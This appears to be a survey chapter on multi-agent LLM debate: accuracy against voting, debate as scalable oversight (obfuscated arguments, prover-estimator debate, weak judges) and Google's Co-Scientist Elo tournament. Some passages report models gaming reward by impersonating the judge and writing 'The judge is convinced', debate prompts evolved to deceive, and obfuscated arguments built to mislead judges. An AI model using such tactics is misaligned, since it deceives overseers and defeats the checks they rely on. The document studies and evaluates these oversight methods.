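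As evidence that debate acts like a fair bet, with no expected gain or loss in accuracy, Choi and colleagues report that the average accuracy of individual agents stays flat over five rounds. But for Qwen, the series starts at 54.0% on arithmetic, where a single agent without debate scored 81.4%, and at 77.4% on the word problems, where the single agent scored 87.1%. The flat series thus seems to start after the first exchange, when the agents had already lost much of their accuracy. A fair bet would not produce so large a loss. On formal logic, the agents' accuracy kept falling, from 49.4% after one round to 40.5% after five.

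Two simple changes to the debate procedure each prevent part of the loss in accuracy. Making an agent keep its answer if it matched the previous round's majority raises Qwen's average in five-round debates from 70.8% to 75.2%. Having an agent adopt the majority answer 30% of the time raises the average to 75.8%. Both results are below the 76.9% from voting without debate. Choi and colleagues reached 82.9% only by preventing agents from changing correct answers, which requires knowing which answers are correct.

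### Groups that lose accuracy

Wynn and colleagues tested groups of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in every combination, on 100 questions from each of three benchmarks. They compared a vote over the first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate, and repeated each test five times. On CommonSenseQA, debate lowered accuracy in all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8.0 points. On MMLU, which has exam questions from 57 subjects, it lowered accuracy in seven groups and raised it in three. On the third benchmark, a set of school word problems, it raised accuracy in six groups and lowered it in four. Many of these changes are no larger than their standard errors, but some are clearly real, such as the drop from 40.0% to 28.0% on MMLU for the group with one Llama agent and two Mistral agents.

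A stronger model did not reliably correct the weaker ones. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6% on MMLU. Debate with one Llama and one Mistral agent raised the group's score from 57.8% to 63.4%, one of the largest gains in the experiment, but that was still 19 points below GPT-4o-mini alone. Even with two GPT-4o-mini agents and one Mistral agent, debate lowered the score from 82.8% to 80.8%.

The harm from debate doesn't depend only on the task. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, Qwen did slightly better with debate than with a vote on common-sense questions but much worse on arithmetic, while several of Wynn and colleagues' groups of models improved on word problems. The model, the prompt and the first answers all seem to matter, so a result from one combination doesn't reliably predict the result from another.

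Longer discussion has not helped much either. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) had three Llama 3 agents discuss questions from StrategyQA, which require several steps of reasoning, for one to ten rounds before voting. Accuracy tended to fall slightly with more rounds, apart from an abrupt rise at round ten that the paper doesn't fully explain. With the number of rounds fixed at three, accuracy tended to rise slightly with more agents. On this dataset, adding agents was therefore a better use of extra computation than adding rounds, but both trends are weak.

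Part of the problem is that the discussion starts from a single draft. In Kaesberg and colleagues' usual set-up, one agent speaks first, and the others tend to polish its answer instead of offering their own. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points when every agent wrote its own draft first, and by 7.4 points when, in addition, the agents saw only one another's solutions from the previous turn and could not discuss them.

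The transcript may also discourage criticism. In a separate test, Kaesberg and colleagues showed agents a final solution and asked whether they wanted to challenge it. The agents challenged 99% of irrelevant solutions and 75% of wrong ones that another model had written. They challenged their group's own solution less often when they could read the discussion that led to it, and on StrategyQA the rate fell by 60%. Replacing the challenged answers did not improve the results, and on the reasoning tasks it made about 3% of them worse.

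### Different models and harder comparisons

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so some researchers expect debate to work better with a mixture of models. Zhang and colleagues tested a simple mixture, in which the scaffold chose at random between GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B for each agent response. Debates using the protocol of Du and colleagues averaged 74.3% over nine benchmarks with only GPT-4o-mini, 69.9% with only Llama and 76.7% with the mixture. Most of the improvement came from questions that only one of the two single-model teams could answer. A more elaborate method, AgentVerse, did worse with the mixture (74.0%) than with only GPT-4o-mini (75.7%).

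These figures support debate less than they appear to. Zhang and colleagues did not test a vote between the two models without debate, so the gain may come entirely from combining the models' knowledge, not from argument. GPT-4o-mini alone, prompted to think step by step, averaged 77.0% on the same nine benchmarks, slightly more than the mixed debate. The debaters were not given that instruction, though, and debate also improved when Zhang and colleagues added it.

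Differences in ability probably explain why mixing models helped here and often hurt in Wynn and colleagues' experiments. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B are close in overall ability, so each can supply what the other lacks, whereas a much weaker partner mostly supplies wrong answers.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, tested this on a task closer to criticism of research. The agents read a response by GPT-4 and decide whether it contains an error, such as a claim its evidence doesn't support or a maths problem that breaks its own requirements. Depending on the pair of models, a judge who always sided with whichever model was right would remove between 18% and 77% of the better model's errors. Debate would be valuable if it removed a large share of those errors.

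Debate in the style of Du and colleagues captured some of the possible gain from combining two models when they were about equally good. When one was stronger, the result was closer to the average of the two, because the stronger model gave up correct verdicts to reach agreement. When the models initially disagreed, their final choice depended little on which was right.

Chen and colleagues therefore designed a collaborative protocol in which two agents debate only if their first verdicts differ. Each agent has to quote its evidence, and a program checks that the quotations are exact. This excludes invented quotations, but a genuine quotation may still fail to support the claim. The agents also point out possible weaknesses in their own claims, add what the other has missed and state how confident they are. A judge then reads the exchange.

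The main measure is the F2 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of objections that are right, with recall $R$, the share of real errors found:

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}.$$

Over ten runs with GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, the collaborative protocol averaged 83.5 with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 83.1 with Llama, compared with 81.0 for GPT-4o-mini alone. Du-style debate reached 82.1 and 82.4, so the protocol's new rules account for only part of a small gain. When paired with the weaker Mistral-Small, GPT-4o-mini scored 79.4, slightly worse than alone.

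The F2 score favours recall so strongly that a checker that rejected every response would score 83 if half of them were faulty. On the maths problems, in a single run, the collaborative protocol had an F2 score of 90.1 and an F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, of 78.4. Together, these scores imply that it found almost every error (recall of almost exactly 100%) but that more than a third of its objections were false alarms (precision of about 64%).

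This study includes the comparison that the mixed-model experiment of Zhang and colleagues lacked. At about 14,700 tokens per item, the collaborative protocol beat a vote over 14 answers from either model. It also beat a vote that sampled both models, even at 28 calls, where the vote's F2 score had levelled off at about 82. This is some of the better evidence that an exchange between models can improve on a vote. However, the advantage is modest, and the team designed the protocol itself and tested it mainly on one benchmark. On school word problems, the protocol had no advantage, scoring 90.6% at 16 calls compared with 90.8% for Qwen2.5-7B on the same budget. On AIME 2024, a much harder set of 30 competition problems, it solved six and Qwen alone solved four.

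Other comparisons at equal budgets are also mixed. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, reports that Wunderlich and colleagues (2026) found that debate or another way of combining answers can do better than voting over independent samples at some budgets and worse at others. A claim that debate beats voting, or the reverse, therefore needs to include the number of calls or tokens.

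### Do debaters respond to the arguments?

Agents could produce all of these scores without weighing any argument. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which three agents answered the question of what someone having fun feels. In the first round, two agents chose "pleasure" and one chose "laughter", and none gave a reason. In the second round, the two switched to "laughter" and the third switched to "pleasure", each out of regard for the other view, so the majority answer changed. Zhang and colleagues observe more generally that agents argue over whether their answers match and seldom examine the steps behind them. They offer this as an impression from individual cases and did not count how often it happens.

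Kaesberg and colleagues told agents to share only their reasoning, not their final solutions, in the hope that they would stop deferring to each other. Average accuracy on StrategyQA fell from 58.3% to 51.9%, and the final responses became more alike. If the agents had mostly been learning from arguments, hiding the answers should have reduced accuracy less. But the instruction also made a small model write in an unfamiliar style, which may account for part of the fall. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's noise experiment, reasoning about unrelated problems usually did as well as the other agents' real arguments, which also suggests that agents were not mostly learning from the arguments.

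In logic puzzles, a program can check each step of the reasoning as well as the answer. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol are one of each, Ann says "I am the knave", and Bob says "Ann is the knight". A knight who said what Ann said would be lying, and a knave would be telling the truth, so Ann is the spy. Bob's statement is therefore false, so he is the knave and Carol is the knight. An agent might reach the same assignment by guessing, or by trusting Bob at one step and not at the next, and it would still get full marks on a test of final answers.

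Wu, Li and Li varied the team's size and make-up, the order and number of turns, the difficulty of the puzzle and whether agents could see one another's confidence. The agents' individual reasoning ability and the team's diversity mattered most, while turn order and visible confidence mattered little. Agents in the minority often abandoned a correction under pressure from the majority. Yet the better teams sometimes overturned a wrong consensus, and improvement was associated with valid reasoning. So debaters can respond to a good argument, at least where each step follows strictly from the last, which is rare in empirical research.

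Qian had groups of two or three agents discuss 50 questions about political and social issues, which had fixed lists of options but no correct answers. In some groups every agent ran on the same model, some used three versions of GPT-5.6, and some mixed GPT-5.6 with two models from other families, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. On each turn, the prompt set a friendly, neutral or hostile tone. The agent then wrote a reply, reported how far it agreed with the argument it was answering, and stated its current position. The other agents saw only the reply.

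The tone of the instructions had a large effect on stated agreement. Agents reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies under friendly instructions, depending on the group, and in 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. A separate model that read the replies without seeing these reports or the instructions gave the same rating in 81.8% to 92.2% of cases, so the replies mostly matched what the agents reported. However, the agents rarely changed their positions. In the two-member groups, they switched options in 4% to 5% of turns, and the option chosen at the end of a line of discussion was the same as at the start in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons.

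Opinion questions have no correct answer, so keeping a position on them is not an error. The record is the same whether an agent considered the objection and found it weak or simply ignored it. The result does show that one line in the prompt can produce heated disagreement, so such disagreement in a transcript is poor evidence that any agent reconsidered.

Stated agreement did predict a switch in one situation, when the other agent had replied with mild disagreement and a member strongly agreed with that reply. These members changed their option every time in the single-model and GPT-5.6 pairs, and 55% of the time in the mixed pairs. Members that mildly disagreed with the same kind of reply switched at most 3.1% of the time.

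Qian also looked for smaller changes in the two models whose internal probabilities outside researchers can see. Objections barely changed the probability of the option a model had already chosen. But when asked to rate its agreement with the text of its earlier position, Qwen3.8-27B moved from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases after an objection. Its rating was lower after a real argument than after neutral filler. It kept its conclusion but endorsed the reasons for it a little less. Inkling rarely changed its rating.

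## Debate before a judge weaker than the debaters

An older proposal uses debate to help a judge reach a verdict, whereas the agents in the previous section debated to improve their own answers. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a way to train models on tasks whose results are too complicated for people to check. Two models each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards that model. Once trained, a model can answer questions without a debate.

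A debater can win by exposing a mistake in its opponent's case, which helps the judge with the parts that are hardest to check. This works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues make that their central claim and leave it to be tested by experiment. Under their rules, a debater wins by refuting any one of its opponent's points, which suits a linked argument, where every premise is needed. For an argument that combines several weak pieces of evidence, they suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack only the overconfident ones.

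### One disputed step at a time

A debate can be much shorter than the argument it tests because it follows a single path through that argument. Suppose a model claims to know the result of a calculation with 64 elementary steps. It first states the intermediate result after step 32, which splits its claim into two halves. If the final result is wrong, at least one half contains a mistake, and a critic chooses which half to dispute. The model then states the result in the middle of that half, and the critic chooses again. After six choices, the disputed part has shrunk from 64 steps to one, which the judge checks.

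These claims form a binary tree with the 64 steps at the bottom. Doubling the number of steps adds one choice, so a calculation with a million steps needs about 20 choices. Irving and colleagues describe the same process for counting the primes in a range, which ends with the judge checking whether one number is prime. They also prove that, with perfect play, a judge with limited time could decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. They treat this result as an analogy, since it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

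The descent depends on the critic choosing the right half each time. Suppose exactly one of the 64 steps is wrong. A critic that knows which one can lead the judge to it in six choices. A critic that knows only that the final result is wrong, and chooses each half at random, reaches the faulty step with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 = \tfrac{1}{64}.$$

In the other 63 cases out of 64, the judge checks a correct step and has no reason to reject the result.

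### Faults that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics questions that were too hard for the judges. Some dishonest debaters made only true claims that together gave a misleading impression. The honest debater had to dispute one of the claims, though none was false. The damaged arithmetic paper has the same problem, because Result 2 is true but does not support Conclusion 2. To address this problem in debates, Barnes and Christiano added to each round the question of which answer is better given the claims made in that round, so a debater can attack a support link as well as a claim.

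They found no solution to another tactic, the obfuscated argument. This is a long argument for a false conclusion in which only a few steps are faulty and neither debater can locate them. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong and still be no better able to find a faulty step than the critic choosing at random among 64 steps.

Barnes and Christiano show how to construct such an argument in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F", which together imply F. Exactly one of these assertions is false, because the conditional is false if A is true and counts as true if A is false. The debater can then split each assertion in a similar way, using a new uncertain statement. Six rounds of splitting produce 64 assertions, only one of which is false. Finding it requires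 settling six of the uncertain statements.

A sound argument of the same length looks almost identical to the judge, because all 64 of its steps pass inspection and 63 of the obfuscated argument's 64 steps do too. A judge who thinks the two equally likely and sees one randomly chosen step pass should raise the probability that the argument is sound only from 50% to 50.4%. The critic's objection doesn't help, since a dishonest critic can also claim that a sound argument must contain a mistake somewhere.

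Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can justify trust in an argument only if the argument is short enough for a random search to find a fault, or robust enough to survive a few faults. If it took 16 wrong steps to overturn the 64-step argument, checking one step at random would find a wrong one a quarter of the time. Their physics debates suggest that the problem isn't limited to contrived logic. As far as they could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for any of the physics questions they studied. The honest arguments were long too, and two of them had about 30 claims when less than half the argument was written. However, Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the faults in the obfuscated arguments.

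### Estimating where the fault might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) makes the critic's job easier. One model, the prover, answers the question and divides its argument into a few subclaims. The critic, called the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then chooses a subclaim to examine and states whether the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right. This repeats until a human can judge the remaining claim directly.

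The prover gains points by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's error. At the last level, the error is the difference between the estimator's probability and the human verdict. At earlier levels, it is the difference between the estimator's probability for a claim and the probability implied by its estimates for the subclaims. The prover also gets an initial reward that depends on how well its answer agrees with the estimator's first estimate.

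In the 64-step example, an estimator that expects one fault but can't locate it gives each step a 63/64 chance of being correct. Suppose the prover can't locate the fault either, picks a step at random and calls the estimate too low. At the last level it gains 1/64 if the step is correct and loses 63/64 if it is faulty. Its average gain is

$$\tfrac{63}{64}\cdot\tfrac{1}{64}-\tfrac{1}{64}\cdot\tfrac{63}{64}=0.$$

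The prover therefore gets nothing for hiding a fault that it can't find itself.

The theory offers one guarantee for each side. An honest prover can earn a positive average reward against any estimator, provided that it can answer every subclaim and that its argument is stable. An argument is stable with parameter $\rho$ if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. For an argument with $d$ levels, the guaranteed reward is $1/\rho^{d+1}$. The other guarantee limits dishonest provers. For every prover there is an estimator, with somewhat more computing power, that keeps the prover's average reward to at most

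$$\frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is right}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a small error. This second guarantee holds even for unstable and obfuscated arguments.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate stability with a majority of drug studies. If eight of 12 studies find that a drug works, overturning two of the eight removes the majority. If the two are chosen at random, each favourable study has a one-in-four chance of being overturned, so $\rho$ is 4. The value is the same for 1,200 studies split in the same proportion. A chain in which every step must hold is much more fragile. Each split in the 64-step calculation has $\rho = 2$, so the guaranteed reward is only $1/2^7$, or 1/128, and the protocol has no real advantage over a random search on such an argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might require machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims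 and use this kind of debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence.

The guarantees also concern average rewards, so the verdict on any one question may be wrong. The protocol rejects a correct argument if the prover can't put it in a stable form. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but its construction uses the correct answers, so training would have to find the estimator some other way. Three additional authors found an error in the main theorem of the paper's first version and corrected it in the version of July 2026. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran the first full test of the protocol with language models and reinforcement learning, and report misaligned incentives despite rewards designed to match the theory.

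Even if everything works, the estimator only prevents the prover from benefiting from a faulty step. It doesn't find the step, so an author who wanted to repair the argument would still not know where to look.

### Judges who cannot see the evidence

Most early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked, as a substitute for greater ability. Irving and colleagues used images of handwritten digits. Their judge was an image classifier that identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. In the debate, two programs saw the whole image, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels, three each. The judge then chose correctly for 88.9% of the images, or 74.4% when the dishonest program didn't have to commit to one digit in advance. Neither program could lie about a pixel, so the judge had no faulty step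 to find. Its verdicts became more accurate because the pixels it saw were more informative than random ones.

Later experiments used language models and short stories. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a common design in which the judge has not read the story and the debaters can support their answers with verified quotations. Experiments with this design usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues without an opponent and has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer.

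Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debate beat consultancy when the story was hidden from the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, report that this advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story, and infer that some of the benefit comes from retrieving evidence. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, claimed to be the first to show that training models to debate makes a judge more accurate.

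Rewarding debaters for winning could also teach them to mislead the judge. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) compared two rewards in debates about hidden stories. They evolved the debaters' instructions without retraining the models, which were Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The 35 starting prompts ranged from using logical deduction to lying. In most groups of prompts, they discarded the weaker half in each of 20 generations and had a model write variants of the rest. The persuasion reward ranked a prompt higher when it won debates, whichever answer it defended, while the truth reward ranked pairs of prompts higher when the judge chose the correct answer.

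The prompts evolved for persuasion lost up to 13.94 points less accuracy on new questions than the prompts evolved for truth, and often matched or exceeded their accuracy there. The evidence is fairly weak. The strongest effects came from the smallest sets of questions, some with only three. With 100 questions and the 32-billion-parameter model, the prompts evolved for truth lost slightly less accuracy. A smaller loss can also result from a lower starting score, and the truth prompts often scored higher on the questions used to select them.

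In one persuasion run, a prompt's ranking correlated with the judge's accuracy at 0.892. But the comparison seems to include a group of prompts that Reedi and colleagues bred to be inept, which probably strengthened the correlation. In another run, deceptive prompts overtook rational ones in the last two generations. The judge could not check any claim against the story, so the experiment measures how accurate its verdicts were and gives no evidence that it found faulty reasoning.

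### Judges who can check the answer

Automatic reviewers usually see the whole paper, so experiments in which the judge can also see everything are more relevant. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary of the results, the gains over consultancy were smaller than when the story was hidden from the judge, and in some settings there were none.

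Elasky and colleagues examined when debate helps a judge weaker than the debaters. One model, the proposer, wrote an answer. A second copy of that model, the critic, accepted or rejected the answer and gave reasons. After two rounds of speeches, the weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. The team used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with answers that a program could check.

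Their main measure, macro-F1, averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that accepts everything scores poorly. They also reviewed transcripts with correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the answer itself. The last two columns of the table give these rates.

| Debater and judge | Task | Judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 with critic | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
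|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59.0% | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 52.0% | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, and the changes in the last two were not statistically significant. A simpler prompt for the judge reduced the first pairing's gain to 7.3 points, mainly because the judge did better without a critic under that prompt. In all three successful pairings, the critic lowered the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 points. The judge's rate of rejecting right answers stayed about the same, so the critics didn't succeed by objecting to everything.

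*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal about these experiments, describes the result as a capabilities threshold that the judge has to reach. Their paper finds, more specifically, that the judge's ability to solve the problems does not predict whether debate helps. In the table, Gemini 3 Flash solved only an eighth of its puzzles and still benefited. Debate helped only in pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. There were only five pairings, and the two conditions held or failed together in each, so the experiment can't show how much each one matters.

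The higher scores don't by themselves show that a judge found a faulty step. In the successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, and a judge that copied the critic's verdict would do as well. The transcripts are better evidence. In one, the judge confirmed a particular fault that the critic had located. The problem asked for a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to $s$. The proposer's program rejected only values of $s$ below $n$, but the smallest possible sum is $2n-1$. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample cases and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave a case where the program failed, the judge derived the minimum itself, checked that three nodes need a sum of at least five, and rejected the program.

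In a transcript from the gpt-oss pairing, the critic also found a real fault. The proposer's program gave the wrong output when $n$ was zero. The judge's table of checks included a special rule for zero that the program did not have, and the judge confidently rejected the critic's objection. Anyone who counted only the faults that critics find would have scored this debate as a success.

Replies made no measurable difference in these experiments. A judge that saw only the answer and the critic's first statement reached the same verdict as one that saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. The gains therefore came from a single independent criticism, not from successive replies that worked down through the argument. Such replies may not be needed for a program with one failing input, because the judge can check the objection immediately. They might be needed for a long research argument,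 but these tasks don't test that.

Replies may matter more in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares training a single model with training through debate, both on mathematics with rewards from a model judge. The single model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. With a deliberately weakened judge, it learned tricks such as impersonating the judge and writing "The judge is convinced". Training through debate reduced the problem. With the weakened judge, letting the first debater reply to the critic brought accuracy close to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. These results concern the accuracy of answers and verdicts, not whether the working was correct.

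Elasky and colleagues also ran pilot debates on mathematics, in which the judge decided only whether the final answer was correct. Models often reached correct answers through nonsensical steps, even on olympiad problems from the previous few months, which they were unlikely to have memorized. A critic could correctly identify one of these steps and persuade the judge to reject the correct answer, which would be scored as a mistake. Elasky and colleagues plan to use problems with a marking scheme for the reasoning, so that the judge can assess individual steps.

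## Google's Co-Scientist and the ranking of hypotheses by debate

The debates in the previous section concerned problems whose answers a program could check. A new scientific hypothesis can't be checked until somebody runs the experiment, so a system that proposes many hypotheses needs another way to choose among them. Google's Co-Scientist holds a tournament in which a model compares two hypotheses at a time and the winner's rating goes up. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) gives the system's prompts and pseudocode and reports laboratory tests of some of its proposals. The paper first circulated as a preprint, and *Nature* published it on 19 May 2026 (Nature Asia, 2026).

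### One hypothesis, step by step

A scientist gives the system a research goal in ordinary language. A supervisor agent then assigns tasks to six specialised agents, all of which ran on Gemini 2.0 in the main experiments. In the pseudocode, the cycle ends when either the number of hypotheses or the number of matches per hypothesis reaches a preset limit, even if the reviews still contain serious objections.

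The generation agent writes the first hypotheses. With one prompt, it searches the literature and proposes something new from what it finds. With another, it simulates a discussion among experts, who start with three hypotheses, criticise them against the scientist's criteria and settle on a refined version, usually after three to five turns. The simulated experts compare rival ideas with each other, or compare an idea with a list of desirable qualities such as novelty and detail.

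Gottweis and colleagues published one proposal together with the system's review of it. The proposal concerns acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and KIRA6, a compound that blocks a protein that helps cells cope with misfolded proteins. In some patients, the cancer cells carry a mutation, FLT3-ITD, that makes them multiply fast. According to the proposal, these cells make so much protein that they are already under stress, so KIRA6 should kill them more readily than healthy cells. The main target is MOLM-13, a laboratory cell line with the mutation.

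The reflection agent reviews each hypothesis, first quickly and without outside sources, then against articles from a web search. In a further step called deep verification, it splits the hypothesis into assumptions and sub-assumptions and judges each one separately, out of context. It checks them only against the literature and the model's own knowledge. The review of KIRA6 lists seven assumptions, six of which are marked plausible, some with a note that they need testing. One of the six is that the stress will affect leukaemia cells more than healthy ones.

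The seventh assumption is that KIRA6 is tolerably safe, which the review calls unknown. Gottweis and colleagues define a repurposing candidate as an existing drug with an established safety profile. KIRA6 had never been through clinical trials, so the missing safety data undermined the claim that it was a repurposing candidate. The review treated the missing data as another open question and recommended testing the idea.

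Judging assumptions out of context can also replace a risky claim with a safe one. A hypothesis about the nerve disease ALS required cellular stress to alter two proteins, Nup98 and Nup62. In the published example of deep verification, the agent checked whether stress alters proteins in this way generally and found strong support, but that gives little reason to believe the claim about Nup98 and Nup62. A separate review of the hypothesis did note that this specific claim needed an experiment.

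Another version of deep verification uses probing questions, which can challenge a support link directly. For a proposal to treat leukaemia with the drug reparixin, one question was why blocking a single signalling route would be enough, given that the disease is known for getting around such blocks. This is a good undercutting objection. The agent answered that many patients would probably need combinations of drugs, but it accepted the proposal because the study plan would settle the question. Almost any hypothesis that comes with an experiment could be accepted for that reason.

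Gottweis and colleagues describe the reviews as a filter, but in their simplified pseudocode every reviewed hypothesis enters the tournament. There the ranking agent reads two hypotheses, their reviews and the scientist's criteria, and chooses the better hypothesis. For top-ranked hypotheses, the model is prompted to simulate a panel of experts who discuss both before it decides. One model writes all the experts' lines and the verdict, so this differs from a debate between separate agents.

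The evolution agent then writes new hypotheses by combining or simplifying the top five, or by looking for an unconventional alternative. The new versions go through review and enter the tournament. The originals stay in it unchanged, so a correction takes effect only if the corrected version beats the faulty one.

Finally, the meta-review agent reads all the reviews and match transcripts and summarises the recurring complaints. The system adds this summary to the other agents' prompts. The KIRA6 proposal, an example of how agents can respond to such feedback, ends with the claim that its more diverse cell lines and other features "all address the feedback from the previous version". The reviewer then asked for a broader range of cell lines.

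### What an Elo rating records

The ratings follow the Elo system, which chess uses to rank players. If hypotheses A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of A is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

After the match, A's rating becomes

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A),$$

where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ limits how far one match can move a rating.

Every hypothesis enters Co-Scientist's tournament with an Elo rating of 1200. If two hypotheses with that rating are compared, each has an expected score of 0.5. With $K = 32$, a common value in chess, the winner gains $32 \times 0.5 = 16$ points and rises to 1216, while the loser falls to 1184. An upset changes the ratings more. A hypothesis rated 1200 has an expected score of 0.24 against one rated 1400, so it would gain about 24 points by winning.

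The rating records how often a model judge preferred one text to others in the same tournament. The formula has no term for whether a hypothesis is true, so a tournament among 50 false hypotheses would still produce a winner with a high rating.

Gottweis and colleagues found that, across 203 research goals, the best hypotheses from late in a run had higher ratings than the best from early on, and they take this as a sign of self-improvement. But the agents that wrote the later hypotheses had a summary of earlier criticism in their prompts, so the ratings alone don't show whether the science improved or the writing came closer to what the judge tends to rate highly.

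### How far the ratings track correctness

To test the ratings against known answers, Gottweis and colleagues entered questions from GPQA, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, as research goals. Answers with higher ratings were right more often, and the top-rated answer was right for 78.4% of the questions. This is evidence that the ranking is somewhat informative about correctness, at least when the correct answer is among a few listed options.

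The reviews distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well. The team measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better review score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would give 0.5. On GPQA, the AUC was 0.643 for reviews without web search and 0.651 for reviews with it.

A second test was closer to the system's real work. The team had Co-Scientist try to rediscover the hypotheses of 200 recent biology preprints without access to their text. On 600 of the resulting ideas, the standard reviews had an AUC of 0.521, barely better than chance, and reviews guided by the meta-review reached 0.597. The guided reviews cover only promising, highly ranked ideas, which are probably harder to tell apart than a random selection. Even so, these figures give little reason to rely on a favourable review of a new hypothesis.

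When the reflection agent reviewed ideas from published papers, web search lowered the average novelty score it gave them from 6.14 out of 10 to 2.38 and raised the average correctness score from 7.4 to 8.46. All these ideas counted as correct, however, so a reviewer that simply became more generous would also have given them higher correctness scores.

When a right and a wrong answer both had high ratings, the ranking agent picked the right one more often by simulating a panel of experts than by a plain comparison. The panel also nearly removed the agent's bias towards whichever answer came second in the prompt. In 2,000 matches between answers of any rating, the panel did no better than the plain comparison with Gemini 2.0 Flash, but it did better with the newer 2.5 Flash. The panel makes the model write more before deciding, so the gains may come from longer reasoning rather than the opposing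 views.

The evidence that evolution improves correctness is weak. On 134 GPQA questions where a revised answer ranked first, the best revised answer was right 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the best original answer. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from a loss of two percentage points to a gain of 11. On the preprint test, the average quality score of the best ideas rose from 4.7 to 5.6 out of 10.

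Expert opinion agreed only slightly with the ratings. Biomedical researchers ranked the output of Co-Scientist and three single models on 11 research goals, without knowing which system had produced each output. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36. The average across four systems is 2.5 when there are no ties, so its lead over a typical competitor was small. The researchers gave it 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. In a separate exercise, cancer specialists rated 78 of its drug proposals highly, but an oncologist had already removed the implausible ones. Gottweis and colleagues say that the comparisons between systems are too small to support reliable conclusions.

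### What the laboratory tested

Laboratory experiments can contradict a hypothesis that every agent rates highly. In the leukaemia study, researchers measured how much of each drug was needed to halve the growth of cells in a dish, with three independent repeats. For the first round, oncologists picked five drugs from the 30 top-ranked proposals, and three of the five inhibited the cells. Some of these candidates already had supporting evidence, and one, binimetinib, had shown limited benefit on its own in an earlier trial with heavily treated patients.

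For the second round, the team told the system to exclude drugs with any earlier preclinical evidence of working against the disease. Experts chose three of the top candidates. Two had little or no effect on MOLM-13, and the third was KIRA6.

| Cell line | Concentration of KIRA6 that halves growth |
|---|---|
| KG-1a, leukaemia | 10 nM |
| NOMO-1, leukaemia | 144 nM |
| TK6, control without leukaemia | 180 nM |
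| HL-60, leukaemia | 870 nM |
| MOLM-13, leukaemia, the proposal's main target | 1,750 nM |

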